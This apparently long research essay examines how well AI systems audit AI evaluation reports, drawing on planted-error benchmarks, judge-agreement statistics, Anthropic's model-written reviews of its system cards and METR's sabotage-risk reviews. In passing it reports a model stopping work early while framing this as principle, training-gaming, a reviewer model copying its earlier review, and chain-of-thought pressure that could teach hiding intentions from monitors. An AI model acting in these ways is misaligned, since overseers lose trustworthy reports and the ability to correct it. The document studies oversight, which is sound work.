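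Someone using GPT-5 in this way would have many false leads to check. It returned about 8.5 excerpts per paper, and if each success came from a single excerpt, only about 1 in 22 excerpts pointed to the planted error. Some of the others may have pointed to genuine mistakes, which earn no credit on the benchmark. A model does earn credit for finding the right passage, even if it doesn't understand what is wrong with it.

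However, 39.1% is a pessimistic estimate of how well GPT-5 finds planted errors in general, because Xi and colleagues had already removed the errors that the planting models could find. This especially lowered GPT-5's score on the errors it had planted itself. It found 30.9% of those and 44.0% of Gemini's. All five models are also at least a year old. Jayaram and colleagues measured large gains on errors in proofs, which suggests that current models would do better here too.

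It is uncertain how far the result carries over to evaluation reports. Planted errors can differ from real ones, and Xi and colleagues damaged the support for claims while leaving the claims unchanged. In a typical overclaim, the evidence is sound but the conclusion is too strong. That may be easier to find, because an auditor can start from the report's relatively few conclusions. But the auditor may also have to notice that something is missing, such as a second attempt at each task, without an altered sentence as a clue.

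### What the text can settle

A language model or a script can often determine from the report alone whether a conclusion is stronger than the evidence. For example, it can check whether a confidence interval includes the threshold, whether a claim about all cyberattacks rests on 40 tasks of one kind, whether two compared models had different tools, or whether the summary omits a qualifier from the body. Anyone can verify these findings by reading the quoted passages or repeating the calculation.

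Other cases depend on how much proof experts require. For these, Olteanu and colleagues cite a useful standard that an interpretation should be credible and survive scrutiny, even if not everyone would have reached it independently. An auditor following that standard wouldn't flag a conclusion just because the auditor would have worded it more cautiously.

Even accounting for sampling error requires choosing a confidence level. The 99% interval for Model M's score runs from about 15% to just over 50%, so it includes a true rate of one half, which the 95% interval excludes. A script can calculate both intervals, but people have to decide whether 95% confidence is strict enough for a claim that a model can't help with serious attacks.

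It is even harder to say how much effort evaluators must put into raising a score before they can claim that a capability is absent. A cybersecurity expert might accept a week of work by a skilled team for a test of simple break-ins but demand months for a test of attacks on power grids. An auditor can list what the evaluators tried, but the report doesn't contain the standard for deciding whether it was enough. It also doesn't contain the standard for how small a risk must be to count as low.

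Asking several language models to identify a paper's limitations is a poor substitute for asking several experts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that, for papers on microbes and cancer, the models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones.

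## Omitted evidence: comparing a report with the records behind it

Suppose Model M's evaluators ran the 40 tasks five times, with slightly different prompts, and published only the lowest score. The passage about Model M would read as it does now, so an auditor with only the report could not tell that four scores had been left out.

Picking the lowest score can make a large difference. If Model M had a 40% chance of solving each task, it would solve 12 or fewer in a single run about 13% of the time. The probability that at least one of five independent runs scores that low is $1-(1-0.13)^5$, or about 50%.

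The 95% interval of about 18% to 45% doesn't allow for this, since the calculation assumes nobody chose the run for its score. An auditor needs the evaluators' records to find the other four runs.

### Where an omission leaves a trace

| Record | What an auditor could look for |
| --- | --- |
| Run logs | Runs, settings and model versions that the report doesn't mention |
| Transcripts | Behaviour that the summary of a test leaves out |
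| Files from abandoned tests | Unfavourable results that staff dropped, and their reasons |
| Earlier drafts | Warnings that someone softened or deleted |
| Internal discussion | Concerns that staff raised and the report leaves out |

Two corrections that Anthropic (2026) made on the same day to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show what such records add. One changed the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. An auditor could have found that mistake by comparing the two passages. The other corrected the account of the BenchCAD benchmark, which had described a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests. An auditor would have needed the grading code or the run logs to notice that. Similarly, a day after publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation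 that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6.

These were mistakes, not omissions, but an auditor could use the same records to look for omissions. With a complete run log, a script can match runs to scores in the report and list the runs left over. Most of these will be harmless, such as crashes and trial runs, and a language model could probably identify many of the harmless ones from notes that staff made at the time. The testing software should write the log automatically, because staff who choose which runs to log can leave the same runs out of both the log and the report.

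Sometimes another public document is enough to reveal an omission. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied heavily on a staff survey. None of the 16 participants believed that, within three months, better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that, according to the Opus 4.6 system card, three participants had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

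An auditor with both documents could find this omission. But METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured the five, and an auditor would need to read the messages or talk to the people involved to investigate that.

### A model with access to internal discussion

The Opus 4.8 system card describes the most direct case of an automated auditor working with internal records. Before publishing the card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion about the alignment assessment. It could also assign parts of the job to other AI agents, called subagents.

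Anthropic asked the model to compare the draft with the state of internal discussions and look for material misrepresentations, important omitted concerns, and other serious shortcomings, ignoring typos and minor mistakes. Anthropic also asked the model for a short opinion to publish. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be as transparent as possible without disclosing competitively sensitive information, drawing undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it could not stand behind.

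Mythos Preview judged the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and found no false statements and no evidence of "bad-faith omission". It suggested three improvements:

1. The draft concluded that Opus 4.8's growing speculation about graders had not affected its outward behaviour. Mythos Preview wanted a clearer acknowledgement that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which roughly means behaving in whatever way earns a good score in training.
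2. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Staff had discussed the pattern prominently, and there was reportedly evidence from the model's internal activity that it knew it was taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview wanted the draft to connect this evidence more explicitly with the feedback from pilot users.
3. The draft made a claim about transcripts from late in training. Mythos Preview recommended confirming that someone had checked the released version of the model across the relevant types of training environment.

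Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. Its short reply didn't address the other two suggestions.

Readers can't tell how much Anthropic changed after the review, because it didn't publish the draft. In the published card's summary of findings, Anthropic still writes that the speculation about graders "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without mentioning there that a specific test was missing. Anthropic lists early stopping among pilot users' complaints, next to the model's habit of telling users to go to bed, and doesn't mention the evidence from the model's internal activity in that list.

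The second suggestion is the best evidence that this kind of audit can work. An outsider could have guessed that there was no test for training-gaming, but could hardly have known which problems Anthropic's staff were discussing internally. By printing the review, Anthropic also told the public something the draft had not made clear.

The overall verdict calls for caution because Mythos Preview compared the draft with what staff had said about the tests, and Anthropic doesn't mention giving it the test data. It would probably have missed a worrying result that nobody discussed, or a mistake that everyone believed. The review states that internal evaluations support the claims about honesty and reduced recklessness, but the model may have known only what staff had written about those evaluations.

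The reviewer, Mythos Preview, was also one of the two models that Anthropic used to run its main alignment test on Opus 4.8, and an auditor can share blind spots with the model that produced the evidence. Anthropic wrote the instructions and decided what to publish, so readers wouldn't know if Mythos Preview had raised a concern that was too sensitive for the public version.

The biggest gap is that Anthropic gives no detection rate. It doesn't report removing known concerns from a draft to see how many the model would notice. Let $q$ be the probability, before the review, that a draft omits something important, and $r$ the reviewer's recall for such omissions. If the reviewer never raises a false alarm, the probability that there is an important omission even though the reviewer found none is

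$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r)+(1-q)}$$

Suppose a report has a 20% chance of omitting important evidence, a figure invented for illustration. If a reviewer finds no omissions, that chance falls to about 2% if the reviewer catches 90% of important omissions, but only to about 18% if it catches 10%. The review of Opus 4.8 could lie anywhere in that range.

### The reviewer that copied itself

Mythos Preview had already reviewed the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 card. According to longform.social's summary of the card, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the model noted that Anthropic had put the assessment together under time pressure, that there were open questions about the results on evaluation awareness, and that evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed.

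This history caused a problem with Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, unless told otherwise, Mythos Preview came across information about its old review and wrote a very similar one instead of starting from scratch. Anthropic therefore added a note that asked it not to read or rely on discussion of earlier reviews and listed places where it might run into "spoilers".

The copying shows that a specific and sensible-sounding review doesn't prove that the reviewer compared the report with the records. Complaints about time pressure and open questions would be plausible for almost any release. Several favourable reviews in a row are weaker evidence than they look if each one may have influenced the next. The copying could be recognised only because there was an earlier review to compare with, so a first review that relied too much on someone else's opinion on Slack would be harder to spot.

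The note seems to have helped, since the complaints in the published Opus 4.8 review differ from those about Opus 4.7. But the model could still access the old material. Removing it would be safer than adding a warning, as with the authors' checklists in Opritoiu's experiment. Anthropic could exclude past reviews from the searchable messages, then use a script to compare the new review with the old ones.

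Anthropic must have run the Opus 4.8 review at least twice to discover the copying, and it published one result. It disclosed a good reason for rejecting the copied version, but not the number of attempts or the text of the rejected reviews. An auditor would want both for the same reason it would want all five runs of Model M.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, also has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", so at least three cards have one.

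### People with inside access

People have reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with a different kind of access. The earliest case here is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which defines sabotage as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not fully negligible.

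Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an insider's account of the project, the team had all the information that the report's authors had, checked the facts, and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

METR also reviewed the pilot report, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and later reviewed the 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In May 2026, it published a review of a section on automated research and development (R&D) in another Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026).

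| Report | What METR had beyond the public text | Main objections | METR's view of the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, Opus 4 | Unredacted drafts, the internal team's draft review, sample data from alignment tests, written and spoken answers, one interview to check them | The model might have bad motives without writing about them in its reasoning, and might recognise tests | Agreed that the risk is low |
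| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence limits what it can do | Agreed, but considered several supporting claims weak |
| Automated R&D, up to Opus 4.6 | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | A small and imprecise survey, and no attention to large speed-ups before full automation | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |

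In the automated R&D review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Someone who saw only the total would probably not have noticed. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes into account changes Anthropic planned to make, repeats the objections about the survey and speed-ups.

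### Asking a question that the records don't answer

METR made its most useful discovery in the pilot by asking a follow-up question. It had sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption was that training had not directly rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. Such rewards or penalties could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who monitors that reasoning.

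Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company revised parts of the report, and METR included the issue in one of its three significant objections. According to Bowman and colleagues, work on the pilot also supported training changes meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

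An auditor that only searched internal messages could easily have missed this. If Anthropic's staff believed the pressure was negligible, their messages would have matched the draft. METR got a better answer because it could make the company check again.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist, to check whether they would give the same answers as Anthropic. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact others privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that employees' answers would match Anthropic's.

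The questions about Opus 4.6 turned up several facts that were missing from the February version of the report:

- Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported.
- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic manual check and found no sign that these were more worrying than the rest.
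- Anthropic had left out the score on a test of rare, deliberate misbehaviour, because it thought it had not drawn out the model's full ability. It confirmed to METR that the score was low.

The omitted SHADE-Arena correction would have made Opus 4.6 look slightly safer, so developers can also omit evidence that favors them. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act unnoticed, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems. Both reactions seem right.

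METR did not review whether Anthropic's report should have included each fact that Anthropic shared privately. So even a reviewer that knows about many omissions may not judge each one. An automated auditor could at least list the facts in a developer's private answers that are missing from its report and let people decide which ones matter.

Reviews like this can improve a report before readers see the final version. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. METR dropped six minor and two significant issues after Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. It did not drop the issue about the survey of 16 people.

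The disadvantage of METR's pilot review is that it took about ten weeks, whereas Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 cards about a month apart. A model can probably search thousands of messages for each new card much faster than METR could repeat the pilot, so the lack of a measured detection rate matters more.

### Control over the records and the review

Access to records helps only if someone has kept them. In the pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, which would make a claim to have found no worrying incidents more convincing. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, increase from 10% to nearly all of its use. If a developer monitors one session in ten, the monitoring records may contain nothing about a problem in the other nine.

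A reviewer with inside access can also tell readers whether a developer has left out anything important and whether it had good reasons. METR compared the public and unredacted versions of the pilot report and found the redactions justified on balance. But it asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted comparison, about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, because the report's argument depended on it, and Anthropic added some of the information. This kind of review lets a company protect trade secrets without asking the public to trust it completely, although the public has to trust the reviewer.

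The developer usually decides whether anyone compares its report with the records behind it. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it.

Developers may also control whether a review is published. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, although METR reports making only one change, rewording a minor issue that revealed too much about how the model had changed since Opus 4.5. If developers block unfavourable reviews, the published ones become a selected sample, like the lowest of Model M's five scores. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies, under agreements that gave those companies no right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement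 but warns that it did not design the pilot behind the report to provide robust accountability.

Even with the veto, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report. If METR had announced a review that never appeared, outsiders would have had reason to ask why.

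## How to test an automated auditor

Anthropic published what Mythos Preview wrote about its draft, but not how often such a review misses a defect. To measure that, we need reports whose defects are already known. There are three main ways to get such reports.

| Source of truth | What it can measure | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects that researchers plant | Recall for the kinds of defect they choose | Planted defects may be easier, harder or odder than real ones |
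| Expert rulings on an auditor's findings | Precision | Experts see only what the auditor found, so its misses stay hidden |
| Errors that authors later corrected | Recall for real errors | The list includes only errors that someone noticed and admitted |

### Planting defects

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

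The 71 depends heavily on how Litvak made the errors. Models quickly reached the top of the scale on his first set, so he made subtler errors, often by deleting text. Xi and colleagues also made FLAWS harder, by discarding errors that a model could find. Scores on such sets are useful for comparing auditors, but they don't show what share of the errors an auditor would find in an ordinary paper.

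The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the disclosures about preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. That is worrying for audits of evaluation reports, which often leave out information. An auditor that works through a reporting standard should do better, because it looks for each item by name.

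The mix of errors is also artificial. Litvak spread his test errors evenly across categories, but real papers may contain far more of some kinds than others. He suggests estimating the real mix by counting the errors auditors find in ordinary papers, then scaling up each kind to account for those they miss. If auditors catch 10% of one kind, the true number should be ten times what they found. (He calls this multiplier the inverse of the false negative rate, but it should be the inverse of the detection rate, as in his example.) As he points out, the method fails for errors that no auditor catches. It would also count false findings as errors unless experts removed them first.

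Someone has to check that the planted defects are real defects. Litvak spot-checked his but did not verify all 100 by hand. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields and manually audited a sample of 40.

Planting errors does not by itself measure how many of an auditor's findings are false. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that matched no planted error were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a better design. It plants 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and also tests the systems on clean copies, where most of the twelve had false-positive rates below 10%. The original papers can contain mistakes of their own, so an expert should check any flag on a clean copy before it is counted as false.

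### Rulings and corrections

Experts can test an auditor without using artificial errors by judging what it found in real reports, but their rulings can't show what it missed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well AI systems find and fix software vulnerabilities, uses precision as its measure of correctness for this reason. People can check every vulnerability that a system reports, but they don't know how many it missed in real software.

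Precision can vary a lot within one set of findings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) checked 48 pieces of feedback that an LLM judge had given on computer-read tables. Twelve were correct, 5 were partly correct, 28 conflicted with the reference answer, and 3 were impossible to verify. Precision was 25% overall, but it was 8 out of 13 in one of the four groups sampled and 1 out of 13 in another, so a different mix of groups would have changed the overall figure.

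Experts also have to rule on the explanation, because an auditor can correctly sense that something is wrong and then name the wrong defect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested the two abilities separately. On medical questions, the best F1 score for telling correct answers from flawed ones was 0.94, and the best model identified the right error in 80% of the flawed answers. Their hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40.1% of them, and human experts did so in 26.4%. (The confidence interval printed under the 40.1% runs from 74% to 87%, the same as for the medical questions, so it is probably a copying error.)

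An auditor can be tested on errors that have since been corrected, which are real and which the authors agree are errors. SPOT uses such corrections, and the changelogs of system cards could supply more. But the cases will come only from companies that openly correct their reports. Some corrected errors, like the cheating rates in the Claude Opus 4 card, also can't be detected from the original text, so an auditor given only the report shouldn't lose points for missing them. The correction may also be in a recent model's training data, or the model may find it online during the test.

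### Ten defects in 200 claims

Suppose a report makes 200 claims, of which 10 are defective. An auditor catches 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the 190 sound claims, which is 19.

| | Defective | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 6 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 171 |

The auditor reports 25 findings, of which 6 are real, so its precision is 24%. Its recall is 60%, and 4 defects remain.

Three out of four findings are false even though the auditor is right about 90% of the sound claims, because there are 19 sound claims for every defective one. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are defective, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of sound claims that the auditor flags, then

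$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If the same auditor is tested on a benchmark where half of the 200 claims are defective, it catches 60 of the 100 defects and flags 10 of the 100 sound claims, so its precision is 86%. The auditor hasn't changed, so a precision figure from a benchmark full of planted defects can be far too high for ordinary reports.

The usual remedy is a second stage that checks each finding. Suppose the checker keeps 5 of the 6 real findings and 4 of the 19 false ones.

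| | One stage | With a checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings | 25 | 9 |
| Real defects among them | 6 | 5 |
| Precision | 24% | 56% |
| Recall | 60% | 50% |
| Defects that remain | 4 | 5 |

Readers of the findings now have much less to read, but the auditor misses one more defect. A checker that is given only the findings cannot recover the 4 defects that the first stage missed. A study should therefore measure recall after the last stage.

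In a real report, nobody would know that 4 defects remain among the 175 unflagged claims. Experts could read a random sample of these claims, but they would have to read many of them. Even a sample of 50 has a 26% chance of containing none of the 4 defects.

Using a second auditor is cheaper. If one auditor finds $n_1$ real defects, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly

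$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one auditor finds 6 real defects, another finds 5, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The formula assumes that the auditors miss defects independently. If both tend to find the same easy defects, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

Ten defects are also too few to measure recall well. The 95% interval for 6 out of 10 is 31% to 83%. For Litvak's 71 out of 100, it is about 61% to 79%, or somewhat wider if errors in the same paper tend to be caught or missed together.

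### Agreement with people

Many studies report how often an auditor agrees with a human expert. In the one-stage example, the auditor agrees with a perfect expert on 177 of the 200 claims, or 88.5%, while an auditor that never flags anything would agree on 95%.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the 83.75% agreement expected by chance, is only 0.29, and it is 0 for the silent auditor. Adding the checker raises kappa to 0.50 even though the auditor then misses one more defect, because kappa gives missed defects and false findings equal weight. These errors aren't equally bad when the claim is about a dangerous capability, so kappa should be reported with recall rather than replace it.

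Chance-corrected measures can also be low merely because most scores are alike, as with the loss-of-control ratings. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), three language models graded conversations from Petri, a tool that tests AI models for bad behaviour. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa but for several raters, was between 0.63 and 0.75 for the behaviour but at most 0.15 for the realism of the scenarios, apparently because nearly all the realism scores were in a narrow range.

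#### A pipeline that scored evidence twice

The November 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues is one of the more thorough attempts to compare an automated reading of AI capability evidence with human ratings. Their agents searched a collection of 53,057 sources for evidence of how autonomously AI systems can find, confirm and fix vulnerabilities. They sorted the results into 16 cells, one for each combination of four tasks and four levels of access, from systems used only inside a lab to models that anyone can download.

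The pipeline scored each cell twice. One run started from notes that other agents had taken on the sources, and the other searched from scratch. The two runs agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a system had reached a given level of autonomy. Another agent settled the differences, and then one agent argued for higher levels and another for lower ones.

Two authors first scored 16 cells themselves and agreed with the pipeline on 10 (63%). They used the comparison to write down their scoring preferences, and the pipeline rescored everything under the new rules. The authors then reviewed the new results against the sources and agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16 cells (94%).

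The rise from 63% to 94% is encouraging, but the pipeline would probably do worse on new evidence. The authors had used their disagreements to write the rules, and in the second round they reviewed the pipeline's answers instead of scoring blind. People may accept a plausible answer they are shown even if they would have chosen a different one themselves. A cleaner test would have used new cells and hidden the pipeline's scores.

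A script also confirmed that 99.6% of the quotations agents took from the most important sources match the source word for word, although this doesn't show that a quotation supports its score.

#### When the people disagree

The two authors agreed on 88% of the steps that both rated, with a kappa of 0.83. This limits what agreement with either of them can prove. If an expert is wrong about 10% of claims, a perfect auditor would agree with that expert only 90% of the time, while an auditor that copied all of the expert's mistakes would score 100%. Once an auditor agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, a higher score no longer shows that it is better.

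Several experts who rate independently and then discuss their disagreements give a better reference. A study should report how the experts split on any claims that stay disputed and leave those claims out of the main score.

#### The Polish procurement exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three language models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a case. The official committee graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. Their grades differed so much that disagreement between experts is a poor explanation for the gap.

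| Draft by | Committee | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100, so the committee failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o would have passed them all. Their scores were close on language and style but differed widely on substance. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every draft 0 points and GPT-4o gave every draft 28 out of 30.

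Subtracting a constant would correct uniform leniency, but it wouldn't work here because the gaps are 51, 60 and 77 points. GPT-4o barely distinguished the best of the three drafts from one that the committee considered hopeless.

This evidence comes from one older judge model and three drafts, and a current model might do much better. The risk of mistaking polish for soundness still applies to system cards, which are usually well written. Even the committee members were at first impressed by how authentic the drafts looked. A validation study should therefore include some polished reports with serious defects and some clumsily written ones that are sound.

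### Stated confidence

An auditor is calibrated if about 80% of the findings to which it gives 80% confidence are real, and likewise for other levels. Suppose the auditor in the one-stage example gave its 25 findings one of two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Real if calibrated | Actually real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 6 | 1 |

This auditor is badly overconfident, since its figures imply 14 real defects and there are only 6. But its ranking is useful, because a person who read only the top ten findings would see 5 of the 6. We could also relabel the two groups as 50% and 7%. These labels would be accurate only for reports with a similar share of defects, so a benchmark in which half the claims are defective is unsuitable for setting them.

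None of this shows anything about the claims the auditor didn't flag. Its calibration on those claims can be tested only if it gives every claim a probability of having a defect.

Tu and colleagues never calibrated BenchGuard's confidence scores, and the evidence from other judges is indirect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judge called Jev, which gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, 2.9% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and each of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The probabilities were therefore a good guide to which verdicts were unstable. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, so only comparing the probabilities with the correct verdicts can show whether they are calibrated.

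### Repeated runs

Other judges are much less stable than Jev. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an LLM judge compared two AI models' answers to a set of prompts, and 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed when the researchers reran the same test. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, presumably because most of the changes cancelled out. The two models were about equally good, so there may have been unusually many close calls.

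Findings that change from run to run matter less to someone ranking models than to someone reading an audit, who acts on individual findings and needs to know whether another run would repeat them. A study should run the auditor several times on each report and give the recall of a typical single run. Combining all the runs would give a higher recall than most users would get, though the difference may be small, since Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and the repeats found no additional errors.

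Setting a model's temperature (how randomly it chooses words) to zero can make its answers more repeatable without making them more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of eleven models that grade essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to the temperature. The temperature hardly affected how harsh or lenient each model was. Averaging many runs of a lenient grader therefore gives a precise score that is still too high.

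Tests should check an auditor's reasons as well as its verdicts. An auditor that flags the same sentence five times for five different reasons would appear perfectly consistent in a study that recorded only the flags. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tracked verdicts and reasons separately over 90 runs per input.

Small changes to an auditor's set-up can affect its results more than chance does. Slater and colleagues gave Petri's auditor records of how a model had behaved on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. In one pairing of auditor and tested model, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The abstract alone produced most of the effect. Petri audits models rather than reports, but the same caution applies to auditors of reports. Measured recall applies only to the model, prompt and set of documents used in the test, so changing any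 of these calls for at least a partial retest.

### Auditors that share mistakes

A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the auditor it checks. If the checker in the 200-claim example made most of the same mistakes as the auditor, it might keep all 6 real findings but reject only 5 of the 19 false ones, which would raise precision from 24% to just 30%.

The same problem affects panels of judges that vote. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they contain about as much information as

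$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Three recent studies measured this, and none of them used evaluation reports. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers behind *SynthAVE* (2026) had models check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, mostly asked them which of two answers is better.

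| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it would be if they made errors independently. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were correct on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been correct on about 99.99% of the items they agreed on unanimously.

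The benefit of choosing judges from different companies is less clear. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families, so switching families helped. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the strongest models, with correlations of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Strong models from different companies may mostly fail on the same hard cases, but adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, barely changed the result.

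#### The case for mixed panels

The best argument for a mixed panel comes from pooling findings rather than voting. When Litvak pooled the findings of the general-purpose models, they covered 91 of the 100 errors, while the best single model found 71. Pooling counts every error that at least one model catches, so the panel benefits even if the models miss many of the same errors.

The drawback is a very long list. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and a person or a program has to sort them.

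Voting is one way to sort them, but the evidence for panels is mixed. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%), because the weaker judges outvoted it. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. They write in their introduction that such a mix had the highest majority-vote accuracy of any combination they tested, but their table shows this for only one of the two datasets. On the other, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, while the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3%.

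Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of claims that experts have already assessed to estimate each judge's accuracy, identify shared mistakes and choose the voting method before applying it to new data. They also warn against counting every vote as a separate observation. On one set of questions, doing so produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of their simulated comparisons where a test that counted each question once did not.

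#### Favouring one's own text

An auditor might be lenient towards text that it wrote or that resembles its own writing. Karp and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges favoured text by language models. In their exam, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ranked Claude's draft above OpenAI's, but three drafts are far too few to rule out favouritism towards the judge's own maker.

Developers use their own models to write and review evaluation reports, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so it matters whether an auditor favours text written by its own model. To test for this, researchers could have several models and a person each write up the same results with the same defect, then compare how often the auditor catches the defect in each version.

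#### Writing to satisfy the auditor

Once developers know which auditor will check a report, they can run it themselves before publication. This helps if they fix the defects it finds, but they might instead just change the wording until the auditor no longer flags them.

Random variation in an auditor's results makes it easy to get a defective report past it. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of catching a certain defect on each run, independently. If a developer writes five slightly different drafts that all contain the defect, there is a 92% chance that the auditor misses it in at least one, and the developer can publish that draft. This can happen without bad faith, because an editor may believe that the last change fixed the problem.

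Following a bad auditor's comments can also make a report worse. In the table-recognition study, 28 of the judge's 48 comments conflicted with the reference answer, so a program that applied all of them would often have replaced correct entries with wrong ones. The study is the closest evidence here, but it involved a program revising tables, not a company trying to look safe. The effect of deliberate gaming on audits of evaluation reports is unknown.

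### A proposed study on evaluation reports

The following design is a proposal. Its numbers are suggestions, chosen to make the results precise enough to use.

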